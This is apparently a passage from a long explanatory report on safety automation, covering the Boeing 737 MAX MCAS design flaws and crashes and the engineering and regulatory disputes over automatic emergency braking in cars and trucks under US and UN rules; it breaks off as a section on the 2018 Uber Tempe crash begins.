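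Partly reversing each MCAS activation could leave the aircraft worse off than not trimming at all. On the cockpit scale, the stabiliser runs from 0 units (fully nose-down) to 17, and a full activation moves it 2.5 units towards nose-down. Suppose it starts at 4.6 and the pilot undoes only 1.5 units after each activation. The stabiliser then ends each cycle one unit lower and reaches the nose-down limit during the fourth activation. If the pilot never uses the trim switches, MCAS does not reset, and the stabiliser stays at 2.1 units after the first activation.

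Pilots could not stop MCAS by pulling back on the control column. On earlier 737s, pulling back during a nose-down trim movement triggered a switch that stopped the movement. Boeing bypassed that switch for MCAS because pilots would be pulling back in the manoeuvres MCAS was meant for, and the switch would have disabled it. Pulling back still moved the elevators, which could offset the stabiliser up to a point.

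Pilots could therefore override MCAS, but an override with the trim switches lasted only five seconds. To stop it permanently, they had to move two cut-out switches between the seats, which also disabled their own electric trim. On the previous 737, one of the two cut-out switches disabled only the automatic trim, so pilots could still use the electric trim switches on the control wheel. On the MAX, either cut-out switch disabled both the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim.

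### More authority, same hazard rating

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. That version could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the g-load and the angle of attack were high, so a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not trigger it alone. In March 2016 Boeing decided to use MCAS at low speeds too. At low speeds the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect, and the manoeuvres do not produce a high g-load. Boeing therefore raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-load condition. The Indonesian investigators' conclusions, quoted by AirInsight, confirm the 2.5-degree limit.

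Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which can reduce the crew's control or increase their workload but should not endanger the aircraft. After the 2016 change, pilots assessed the failure again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating.

US guidance allows a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous failure once in 10 million, and a catastrophic failure once in a billion. In a fleet of 350 aircraft each flying ten hours a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours would happen about once a month. The Indonesian investigators also pointed out that the "major" rating did not require Boeing to do a more rigorous analysis of the failure, which might have drawn attention to the single sensor.

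Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as only "major" because it assumed that the crew would correct it promptly. That rating allowed Boeing to leave MCAS dependent on one sensor.

The FAA was poorly placed to challenge this. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that an international panel reviewing the certification found the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposed certification work adequately. The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who carried out such work on the FAA's behalf. Reuters reported that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

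### The assumed pilot

Boeing told the NTSB it had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement, could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, and would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column. It also assumed that if the nose-down movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure from memory, which includes using the cut-out switches. The FAA's rules and guidance permitted these assumptions.

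According to Malaysiakini, the Indonesian report found that Boeing's assessment assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. The crew in the first accident took about eight seconds, as did the crew who had the same problem on the previous flight. MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.8 degrees in three seconds and 2.2 degrees in eight, which is almost a full activation.

Boeing had tested the assumptions in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause such an activation in service, so the pilots did not experience its other effects. In both accidents, these included conflicting airspeed and altitude readings and activation of the stick shaker, which noisily vibrates the column to warn of a stall. Test pilots in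 a simulator session are probably also more prepared for a failure than an airline crew just after takeoff.

The real failure also did not look much like a runaway stabiliser. Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds and then paused, and it stopped whenever the pilot trimmed. Pilots were also used to seeing the 737's trim wheel move by itself, because another automatic function routinely turns it during manual flight.

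The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots' responses. It recommended that, for the MAX and other airliners, the FAA require manufacturers to account for all such alerts whenever they assume pilots will promptly correct a problem. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways to test these assumptions.

### Lion Air Flight 610

The first accident began with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. According to the Indonesian investigation's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019), the newly installed sensor was faulty and read about 20 degrees too high.

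On the next flight, the stick shaker came on at takeoff and stayed on until landing. MCAS activated when the crew retracted the flaps. They countered it several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain then used the cut-out switches. When he switched the trim back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the trim off again. The crew completed the flight using the manual trim wheel.

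The captain reported the speed and altitude alerts to an engineer, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cut-out switches. The defect entry was incomplete, and the mechanics did not fix the problem.

On 29 October 2018 a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, with the same false reading. MCAS activated after they retracted the flaps, and they trimmed the nose back up. After the second activation they extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes until they retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each activation at first but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

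The accident crew did not use the cut-out switches, which could have saved the aircraft, as the previous flight shows. But even the previous crew needed several MCAS activations to work out what was happening.

The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found both flaws in the plane's design and certification and a series of errors by Lion Air's pilots and mechanics.

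### What pilots had been told

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for MAX pilot training about the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. That group had agreed to leave MCAS out of its training report. Indonesian investigators identified the lack of information on how to deal with MCAS failures as one of the factors (The Jakarta Post, 2019).

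The crew of Lion Air 610 did not know MCAS existed and had to deduce its rules while the stick shaker was active. If they had known that MCAS works only with the flaps retracted, they would have had a reason to leave the flaps extended once the nose-down movements stopped. They would also have understood that trimming could not end the problem if they had known about the five-second reset.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to turn off electric trim with the cut-out switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. It also noted that they could first use electric trim to relieve the force on the column. The directive did not name MCAS, but Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later. The MAX continued to fly with MCAS unchanged.

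### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

The final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), reconstructs the second accident almost second by second. On 10 March 2019, just after the aircraft took off from Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The captain's stick shaker started, and his display began to show speeds and altitudes below the true values.

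The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. The third time, it stayed on for 32 seconds, but because it used the same false data, it lowered the nose to gain speed the aircraft did not need. The autopilot then disconnected, and because the crew had just retracted the flaps, nothing prevented MCAS from acting.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects | 4.6 units |
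| 05:40:00 | First MCAS activation, lasting 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second activation; captain interrupts it and trims nose-up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew use the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Crew have switched the trim back on; two very short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
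| 05:43:21 | Fourth activation, lasting about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends | – |

The first officer suggested the cut-out switches 35 seconds after the first activation began, and the captain agreed. Using the switches was the central step of the FAA's directive, and it stopped MCAS. But the captain had undone only the second activation, so the stabiliser was still 2.3 units further nose-down than before the first activation. With the electric trim off, the crew could correct this only with the manual wheel.

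About a minute after the cut-out, the first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. The force of the air on the tail grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. The crew had selected 238 knots, but by then the aircraft was flying at more than 340 and soon reached 360 to 375, where the force is about 2.4 times what it is at 238. Pulling on the column also loads the stabiliser, which makes the trim wheel harder to turn.

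The engines had stayed near takeoff power. The false angle-of-attack reading had corrupted the left airspeed value, and when the flight management computer detected that the left and right values disagreed, it stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The pilots received no explicit alert about this and did not reduce the thrust themselves.

For the two and a half minutes that the electric trim was off, the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms). US certification rules allow up to 75 pounds of two-handed force for short periods and 10 pounds for long ones. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the trim to relieve such forces, but this crew had switched off their electric trim to stop MCAS.

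The pilots also had to make sense of the alerts. The stick shaker warned of a stall, and from 05:41:20 a clacking sound warned that the aircraft was flying too fast. Ground proximity warnings had sounded during both MCAS activations. Nearly three minutes after the first activation, the pilots checked the caution messages and found one about anti-icing for the left angle-of-attack sensor. The message did not connect the sensor with the stabiliser's movement.

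The crew then switched the electric trim back on, against the directive, presumably because they could not hold the nose up much longer. They made two very short nose-up inputs and tried to engage the autopilot. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS activated again. The aircraft pitched more than 40 degrees nose-down and hit a field at about 500 knots, killing all 157 people on board.

Holding the trim switch for longer might have saved the people on board. At 05:40:28 the captain had held it for nine seconds, which interrupted MCAS and reversed the trim it had just applied. Nobody knows why the last trim inputs were so short.

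### The dispute over the Ethiopian findings

The Ethiopian bureau named repeated MCAS activations as the probable cause. Flightradar24 notes that the NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, then took the highly unusual step of publishing separate comments on the report. Both objected that the report included too little about the crew, though neither disputed that MCAS had pushed the nose down.

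Part of their case concerns the 76 seconds between the start of the stick shaker and the first MCAS activation. AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023) says the BEA wanted the report to add five crew-related contributing factors. These included the failure to carry out the stall recovery manoeuvre and the unreliable-airspeed checklist immediately after takeoff. According to FlightGlobal, the BEA also criticised the crew for using the autopilot contrary to procedures, not reducing thrust and making too little use of electric trim.

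The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian report stresses earlier electrical and flight-control faults on the four-month-old aircraft, and says witnesses and airport staff found no bird remains. The NTSB thought something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor's vane. The BEA's one-line account of the accident likewise begins with damage to the sensor, followed by inappropriate crew actions and the activation of MCAS. The cause matters to Boeing and the airline, but MCAS should have tolerated the sensor failure in either case.

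John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Delta Air Lines and Airbus, said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that investigators should have explored more fully why the crew did not take effective action. This criticism is reasonable. The captain had 8,122 flying hours but only 103 on the MAX, and the first officer had 361 hours total. His training on the differences between the MAX and the previous 737 was a computer-based course. Airlines could learn from knowing how that preparation affected the flight.

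### How much the crews explain

The best evidence that the crews' actions contributed to the accidents is that one of the three crews landed safely. Lower thrust would also have kept the Ethiopian aircraft slower, which would have made the trim wheel easier to turn. Without the faulty replacement part and the incomplete defect entry, Lion Air 610 would probably have been an ordinary flight.

Certification is supposed to allow for ordinary crews and maintenance. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. If only one crew in 100 would crash after such a failure, the chance of two or more crashes in three cases would be about one in 3,400. Three cases are too few to estimate the true rate, but they are enough to show that Boeing badly overestimated how reliably crews would respond.

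The stick shaker and unreliable airspeed were alarming, but both aircraft were otherwise flyable, and pilots can normally keep control in that situation by setting a sensible pitch and thrust. MCAS made the crews' errors in trimming and thrust fatal. The deaths therefore resulted mainly from a risk induced by MCAS, whose benefit was better handling in manoeuvres that airline pilots seldom fly.

### The redesign

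Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. In its preliminary review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and its repeated commands after a reset as the second. Boeing says the new version of MCAS acts only if both sensors agree and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the column.

| Change | What it repairs | What remains |
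|---|---|---|
| MCAS acts only if both sensors agree | One false reading could trigger it | Two sensors stuck at the same wrong value would still agree |
| One activation for each high-angle event | The five-second reset allowed endless repetition | One false activation is still possible |
| The column can always overcome MCAS | Repeated activations could exceed what the elevators could offset | The pilot must still notice and pull |
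| New manuals and simulator training | Pilots did not know the system existed | Airlines must keep the training up |

With only two angle-of-attack sensors, the computers can detect a disagreement but cannot outvote the bad sensor, whereas a nuclear reactor's protection system can because it uses three or four sensors. The redesigned MCAS therefore switches itself off when the sensors disagree. A pilot who reaches a high angle of attack with a failed sensor gets no help from MCAS. Since both events are rare, they should almost never coincide, so this loss is small compared with the danger of a false activation.

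The limit on authority matters most if the other changes fail, because it applies whatever the cause of a false activation. The sensor comparison only protects against faults that engineers anticipated. The limit makes the new MCAS closer to soft protection.

In December 2022 the US Congress also required the MAX to have an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker. Airlines have until three years after the MAX 10, the largest version, is certified to modify the MAX aircraft they already fly.

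After the A320 pitch-down of October 2025, EASA required a repair before the next flight, whereas after Lion Air 610 the FAA relied on pilots to follow a revised procedure. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the FAA, because airlines could already install a fix for the A320, while Boeing was still working on the new MCAS software when the second MAX crashed.

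## Automatic emergency braking in cars and trucks

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) warns the driver of an impending crash and brakes if the driver does nothing, or brakes harder if the driver presses the pedal too gently. Volvo introduced the first system in 2008 for slow city traffic, according to Hrishikesh S (2024) of S&P Global Mobility. Almost all new cars in the US now have one. An airline can train its pilots for a system that may move the controls, but most drivers learn how AEB feels when their own car suddenly brakes.

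### From detection to braking

Most systems use a camera, a radar or both. Radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing, even in the dark, but it is poor at recognising what the object is. A camera is better at telling a car from a road sign, but it needs light. A computer tracks each object, predicts its path and checks whether that path crosses the vehicle's own.

Other cars are fairly easy to detect because they are large and solid and reflect radar well. Pedestrians are harder to detect. Auto.cz's *Všechna nová auta musí nově hlídat chodce* ("All new cars must now watch for pedestrians", 2026) notes that their outline keeps changing, their clothing varies, and they usually step into the road from the side or from behind a parked car.

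The basic measure of danger is time to collision, the distance to the object divided by the closing speed, like range tau in TCAS. It overestimates the time left when the car ahead is braking. Suppose two cars travel at 50 mph, 12 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at half a g. One second later, the time to collision is still 1.9 seconds, but the cars will touch in 1.2 seconds because the closing speed keeps growing. The computer therefore also has to estimate how hard the car ahead is braking.

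The system warns the driver before it brakes, but often only shortly before. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which many countries outside the US use, requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking if the system can predict the crash that early and the car is going too fast to avoid it completely. If the system can't predict the crash that early, it must warn as soon as it detects the danger. With only 0.8 seconds of warning, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react won't brake before the system does.

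### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and can brake at a rate a. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At speed v it would cover that distance in v/(2a) seconds, so this is how long before the impact it has to start braking:

latest braking = v ÷ (2a)

A driver who steers around the obstacle has to move the car sideways by some distance w. With a sideways acceleration of a_lat, the car moves ½ × a_lat × t² in t seconds, which gives

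latest steering = √(2w ÷ a_lat)

Speed appears only in the first formula, so if the car goes twice as fast, it has to start braking twice as early, but the driver can start steering just as late as before.

On a dry road, a car might brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the driver has to move over by 1.8 metres, about the width of a car, and the car accelerates sideways at 5 metres per second squared, the driver can still steer clear until 0.85 seconds before impact.

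| Speed | Braking must start | Steering is possible until | Braking starts, compared with the last chance to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 mph (10 m/s) | 0.63 s before impact | 0.85 s before impact | 0.22 s after |
| 30 mph | 0.85 s | 0.85 s | At the same moment |
| 37 mph | 1.04 s | 0.85 s | 0.19 s before |
| 50 mph | 1.40 s | 0.85 s | 0.55 s before |
| 62 mph | 1.73 s | 0.85 s | 0.88 s before |

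The figures are idealised, because brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force and a car also takes time to respond to the steering wheel. Poor grip makes the difference larger. If a wet road halves both accelerations, a car at 62 mph must start braking about 3.5 seconds before impact, while the driver can still steer clear until 1.2 seconds before.

### Why high-speed requirements invite nuisance activations

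Below about 30 mph, an automatic brake can wait until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. If the car is still heading toward it at that point, the driver has almost certainly made a mistake and is unlikely to complain about the braking. Auto GCAS in the F-16 can wait for the same reason.

At 62 mph, the computer must start braking 48 metres from an obstacle to avoid hitting it, although an attentive driver could steer clear until 23.5 metres away. The computer has to act before it can tell whether the driver is distracted or about to pull out around a stopped car, so it will sometimes override an attentive driver. If it waits until the driver can no longer steer clear, 0.85 seconds before impact, the car will hit the obstacle at about 44 mph.

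A requirement to avoid every collision at high speed therefore pushes manufacturers towards nuisance activations. This effect is inferred from the two formulas, not measured, and they don't give its size, which depends on how often drivers wait until the last 1.73 seconds to steer. Many would have moved over well before then.

The light-aircraft system described in the section on private aircraft avoids this conflict by tracking three escape routes and acting only when the last one is about to close. An automatic braking system can only brake, and at high speed a driver may still be able to steer around an obstacle after it is too late to stop. A car that could also steer itself might wait longer, but it would need to confirm that the next lane was empty.

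The problem is bigger for heavy trucks. At 62 mph, a truck that slows by 5 metres per second every second has to start braking 2.8 seconds before it would hit an obstacle. Trucks can't swerve as sharply as cars, but even with half the sideways acceleration, the driver could still steer clear until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Pedestrians are difficult for automatic braking because they can stop within a step. At 40 mph, a car has to start braking 1.1 seconds before it would hit someone. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers about 1.6 metres in that time, so one on course to meet the middle of the car is still about 0.7 metres outside its path. The system has to brake even though the pedestrian may have seen the car and be about to stop.

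### How many crashes AEB prevents

The largest American study, *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with the government. It used data from 98 million vehicles and about 21 million police-reported crashes. The researchers compared cars with and without AEB, and used crashes that AEB could not have affected to adjust for differences in how much people drove. AEB cut crashes into the back of another vehicle by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023.

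The benefit for pedestrians and cyclists was much smaller, at 9%. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, had found a larger effect in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022). Cars that could brake for pedestrians hit them 27% less often than similar cars without the function. But she found no benefit on dark roads without street lights, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

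In an older European study, *Effectiveness of Low Speed Autonomous Emergency Braking in Real-World Rear-End Crashes*, Fildes and colleagues (2015) pooled crash data from several countries and found 38% fewer rear-end crashes in cars with early, low-speed systems. They used a similar method to allow for exposure.

A reduction of about half is much smaller than the 93% in the earlier illustrative calculation. One reason is that these studies count crashes, so they leave out the benefit when a car brakes from 40 mph to 10 mph before hitting something. They also measure only how often cars with AEB run into others. A full account would subtract crashes in which another driver hits the back of a car that braked for no reason.

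### False activations on the road

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes for no real danger. The base-rate problem makes some phantom braking almost inevitable, but nobody knows how often it happens, since most drivers who experience it do not report it. Those who do report it may be mistaken, because a driver who missed a real danger will also think the car braked for nothing. A complaint therefore shows that something alarmed the driver, but it takes an investigation to establish whether the system was defective.

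In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints of needless braking. Six alleged a collision with minor injuries. NHTSA extended the investigation to about 3 million cars in 2024, and the case is unresolved. Honda suggested that some customers had not properly understood the system's limits. If so, at least some of the events were nuisance activations.

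NHTSA opened another investigation, into Freightliner trucks, in May 2023 after 18 complaints that trucks had braked with no obstacle ahead, sometimes stopping completely in a traffic lane. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* (2026) cites hundreds of reports, including 24 of crashes, 13 of injuries and one of a death. The larger count probably includes reports that investigators gathered later. According to Land Line, the investigation was still open in November 2026, so these are allegations rather than findings. The magazine belongs to a truckers' association that has criticised AEB on heavy trucks.

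In the Paccar recall of November 2026, by contrast, the manufacturer identified the fault. The radar software in some new Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks did not save its settings properly and went back to a default that placed the radar too far to the left. The truck could then brake for slow or stationary objects in the next lane. Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks but estimated that 0.1% of them, or about six, had the fault. It had received eight reports and knew of no injuries.

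These were erroneous activations. The radar correctly detected a real object, but the computer calculated the wrong position for it, so dealers are updating the software. Truckers have blamed other false braking on shadows under bridges and guardrails on bends. That is a different problem, because the sensors may be working properly and still misread the scene.

Hrishikesh S. reports that Toyota, Subaru, Ford, Honda and General Motors have all recalled vehicles in the US to fix unexpected braking. Confirmed defects are therefore not limited to one company or one type of sensor.

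### The US standard

In 2021 the US Congress told the government to make automatic emergency braking compulsory. NHTSA responded in May 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which it forecast would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. Manufacturers asked the agency to reconsider, and it published its answers that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

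Automatic emergency braking must work at any speed from 6 to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead, and from 6 to 45 mph for a pedestrian. On the test track, at speeds up to 62 mph, the car must not touch the vehicle or dummy in front of it. In the fastest tests, a robot also presses the brake pedal to imitate a driver who brakes too weakly. The standard does not specify when the brakes must come on.

There are also two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover a trench in the road, which reflects radar strongly. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. NHTSA chose these because it considered them the most common situations that cause false activation, and it acknowledges that they are not comprehensive. Like Blackbird's test flights, these tests can't measure how often a rare failure happens. To show that a car brakes falsely less than once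 in 10,000 encounters, testers would need about 30,000 encounters without a false activation.

Manufacturers are not allowed to fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except on some police vehicles. They may fit controls, such as a towing mode, that disable it as a side effect. The system may also reduce its own performance or shut down if it detects a fault, as long as it alerts the driver.

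### What the manufacturers objected to

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, argued that the ban on any contact was impracticable. No car in NHTSA's 2020 tests met all the requirements. In the 2023 tests, only one car avoided the vehicle ahead in every type of test, and it did not do so on every run. NHTSA replied that this car had come very close to meeting the standard without being designed for it, and that it cost less than the average new car. The agency also pointed to rapid progress in IIHS tests at 43 mph, in which 10% of 2023 models and 56% of 2024 models avoided hitting a stationary car on every run.

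Carmakers also wanted a vehicle to pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. The agency refused because its older braking standard allows repeated runs to make up for differences between human test drivers, whereas robots do the braking in the AEB tests. But sensors and software also vary from run to run, and a car that succeeds in 99% of runs has a 60% chance of succeeding in 50 runs in a row.

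A manufacturer can gain a safety margin by making the car brake earlier. The Alliance noted that in NHTSA's low-speed tests of three vehicles, the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. To be sure of passing, a manufacturer would have to add an allowance for that variation to the times in the table, which would cause more nuisance activations.

Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h (6 mph), partly to reduce false activations. NHTSA calculated that this would cause 2,192 more minor injuries to pedestrians a year, 31 moderate ones, three serious ones and one death. That would cost about $179 million, or 4.9% of the standard's benefit for pedestrians.

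Judging by the braking formula, the proposal would probably also do little to reduce false activations. If a car were allowed to hit a stationary obstacle at 6 mph rather than having to avoid it, it could start braking only 0.02 seconds later at 62 mph and 0.05 seconds later at 22 mph. Lowering the top test speed from 62 mph to 37 mph would make far more difference, because the car could wait until 1.04 seconds before impact to brake instead of 1.73.

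### The argument over false activations

The main dispute was whether the standard would make phantom braking more common. Toyota argued that the high test speeds would force cars to brake earlier, and that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians who change course. The Alliance added that a driver following an automatically braking car could not react as fast as the car and might hit it.

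NHTSA called these objections largely speculative because the manufacturers had not shown that false activations would increase, or by how much. It also knew of no data that could settle the question. Its cost–benefit analysis assumed that the false activation rate would stay the same as in existing cars. NHTSA considered this assumption reasonable because the estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, so even a substantial increase in false activations was unlikely to make the standard's costs exceed its benefits.

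The arithmetic supports that conclusion, since harm from extra false activations would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the costs exceeded what was left. But this shows only that the standard is better than no standard, not that a test speed of 62 mph is better than one of 50 mph. To show that, the agency would have to compare the lives saved by raising the test speed from 50 to 62 mph with the extra false activations the increase would cause, and it had no figures for those activations.

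The manufacturers had data that the agency lacked. They design the systems and can record when the systems activate, so they were better placed than anyone to estimate how earlier braking would change the rate. They didn't provide an estimate, which weakens their case, but the mechanism they described is no less plausible.

The two sides also disagreed about who should deal with false activations. The Alliance thought it unfair to order manufacturers to make their systems more sensitive and then make them recall cars that braked too readily. NHTSA answered that the standard does not require false braking, which it regards as an engineering failure, and that recalls suit a problem that takes so many forms. This answer works well for faults such as Paccar's, but it is less convincing when a car correctly brakes for a real obstacle that its driver is about to steer around, because the standard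 may leave the system no time to wait for the driver to steer.

### Whether drivers should have an off switch

The Alliance and Volkswagen wanted drivers to be able to turn AEB off for racetracks, parades, off-road driving or a kayak that overhangs the windscreen. Volkswagen supplied data on more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where it is allowed to fit an off switch. Drivers had turned AEB off in fewer than 0.005% of over 12 million trips, or roughly 600. NHTSA replied that American roads and driving habits are different, and that a well-designed system would recognise an overhanging kayak.

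Volkswagen's figures show that hardly any drivers turned the system off, far fewer than the 30% at which automatic braking would lose its advantage over a warning in the earlier example. An off switch would therefore reduce safety only slightly, but the case for including one is also weaker because so few drivers seem to need it.

However, the European cars were built to a rule that allows later braking. Drivers also have to turn the system off again on every trip, so some who want it off may leave it on. The data therefore don't show what Americans would do with cars that brake earlier at higher speeds.

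### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance challenged the standard in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. Three days later, the incoming Trump administration ordered a review of recent rules, and the court soon suspended the case at the government's request. The National Law Review reports that the case was still suspended when the government told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing to amend the standard.

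On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change. The agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes a notice of proposed rulemaking with 60 days for public comment, but it makes the change sound final. FenderBender, a trade magazine for repair shops, reported that the agency "has extended" the deadline.

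In 2024, the agency cited rapid improvement in the technology as evidence that manufacturers could comply by 2029. It now says that progress has been slower than expected, and that preliminary tests show 2025 models have difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Cicchino also found no benefit for pedestrians in these conditions. The agency worries that manufacturers might be unable to certify some cars, and so unable to sell them.

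It has also asked for data, which neither side had in 2024, on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. Safety campaigners oppose the delay. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the same department was speeding up the approval of self-driving cars that rely on automatic braking.

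Standard 127 does not cover heavy trucks. NHTSA and FMCSA's *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023) proposed a similar requirement for them, but the agencies had not adopted it by November 2026.

### The European approach

UN Regulation 152 allows some collisions that the US standard does not. This comparison uses the regulation's original 2020 version, which the UN has since amended, including to add cyclists.

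| | US Standard 127 | UN Regulation 152 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Must operate for vehicles ahead | 6–90 mph | 6–37 mph |
| Must operate for pedestrians | 6–45 mph | 12–37 mph |
| Stationary car, approached at 37 mph | No contact | Impact at up to 22 mph |
| Pedestrian, approached at 37 mph | No contact | Impact at up to 28 mph |
| Switch to turn the system off | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |

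A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can meet every UN limit for a stationary car ahead without braking earlier than about 0.73 seconds before impact. By then, on the earlier assumptions, the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. This may be deliberate, since the regulation's drafting papers include a German presentation titled "Braking at the Point of No Return".

When the danger is real, waiting to brake makes the impact harder, and a pedestrian may not survive being hit at 28 mph. The US standard places more emphasis on preventing that impact, while the UN regulation places more on not interfering with a driver who might still avoid it.

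The United Nations also requires manufacturers to design the system to avoid braking when the driver would not recognise an impending collision. Manufacturers must demonstrate this to the approval authority in a list of scenarios. According to the regulation's introduction, the requirement is meant to keep false warnings and false braking from becoming so frequent that drivers switch the system off.

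If there is a switch to turn automatic emergency braking off, it must take at least two deliberate actions to use and must not work above 10 km/h. The system comes back on each time the driver starts the car. A warning light stays on while the system is off.

The regulation also lets the driver cancel the braking while it is happening. Any action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency may count, such as flooring the accelerator, steering or using the indicator. Each manufacturer decides which actions cancel the braking in its cars. A driver who is already swerving around an obstacle can therefore stop the brakes from interfering.

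Letting the driver cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator is less useful against a false activation. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to understand what is happening and press the accelerator will have slowed from 62 mph to about 35 mph under full braking, and the car behind may already have hit them. The design also assumes that the driver presses the accelerator intentionally, but a driver who panics and presses it instead of the brake could cancel a correct intervention.

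Since 7 July 2026, every newly registered car in the European Union must be able to brake for pedestrians and cyclists as well as for vehicles. Auto.cz complains that the new systems often brake for no good reason. In a typical case it describes, a car is travelling at about 15 km/h when a pedestrian walks briskly towards the road, makes eye contact with the driver and clearly intends to stop, but the car brakes violently. Its journalists say they have seen this in cars of many makes and prices.

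These are anecdotes, but they suggest that high test speeds are not the only cause of nuisance activations. At 15 km/h a car can stop in about a metre, so it could start braking as late as a quarter of a second before impact. Auto.cz suspects that manufacturers make their systems oversensitive to be sure of passing the approval tests. If so, engineers could make the car brake slightly later at low speeds, which would reduce the problem without reducing protection.

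According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152*, France submitted a paper on false activation and driver intervention to the responsible UN working group in September 2025. At the same session, Germany proposed work on braking for pedestrians at night. In January 2026, after a French workshop on the subject, the group considered ways to make automatic emergency braking more reliable.

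## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: automatic braking held back to avoid false activations

To reduce false activations, Uber's self-driving division designed its test cars so that they delayed automatic braking while the computer checked the danger again. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

Uber had added its own sensors and driving computer to the car, a Volvo XC90. The computer drove a mapped route by itself, and an Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings.

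### The last 5.6 seconds

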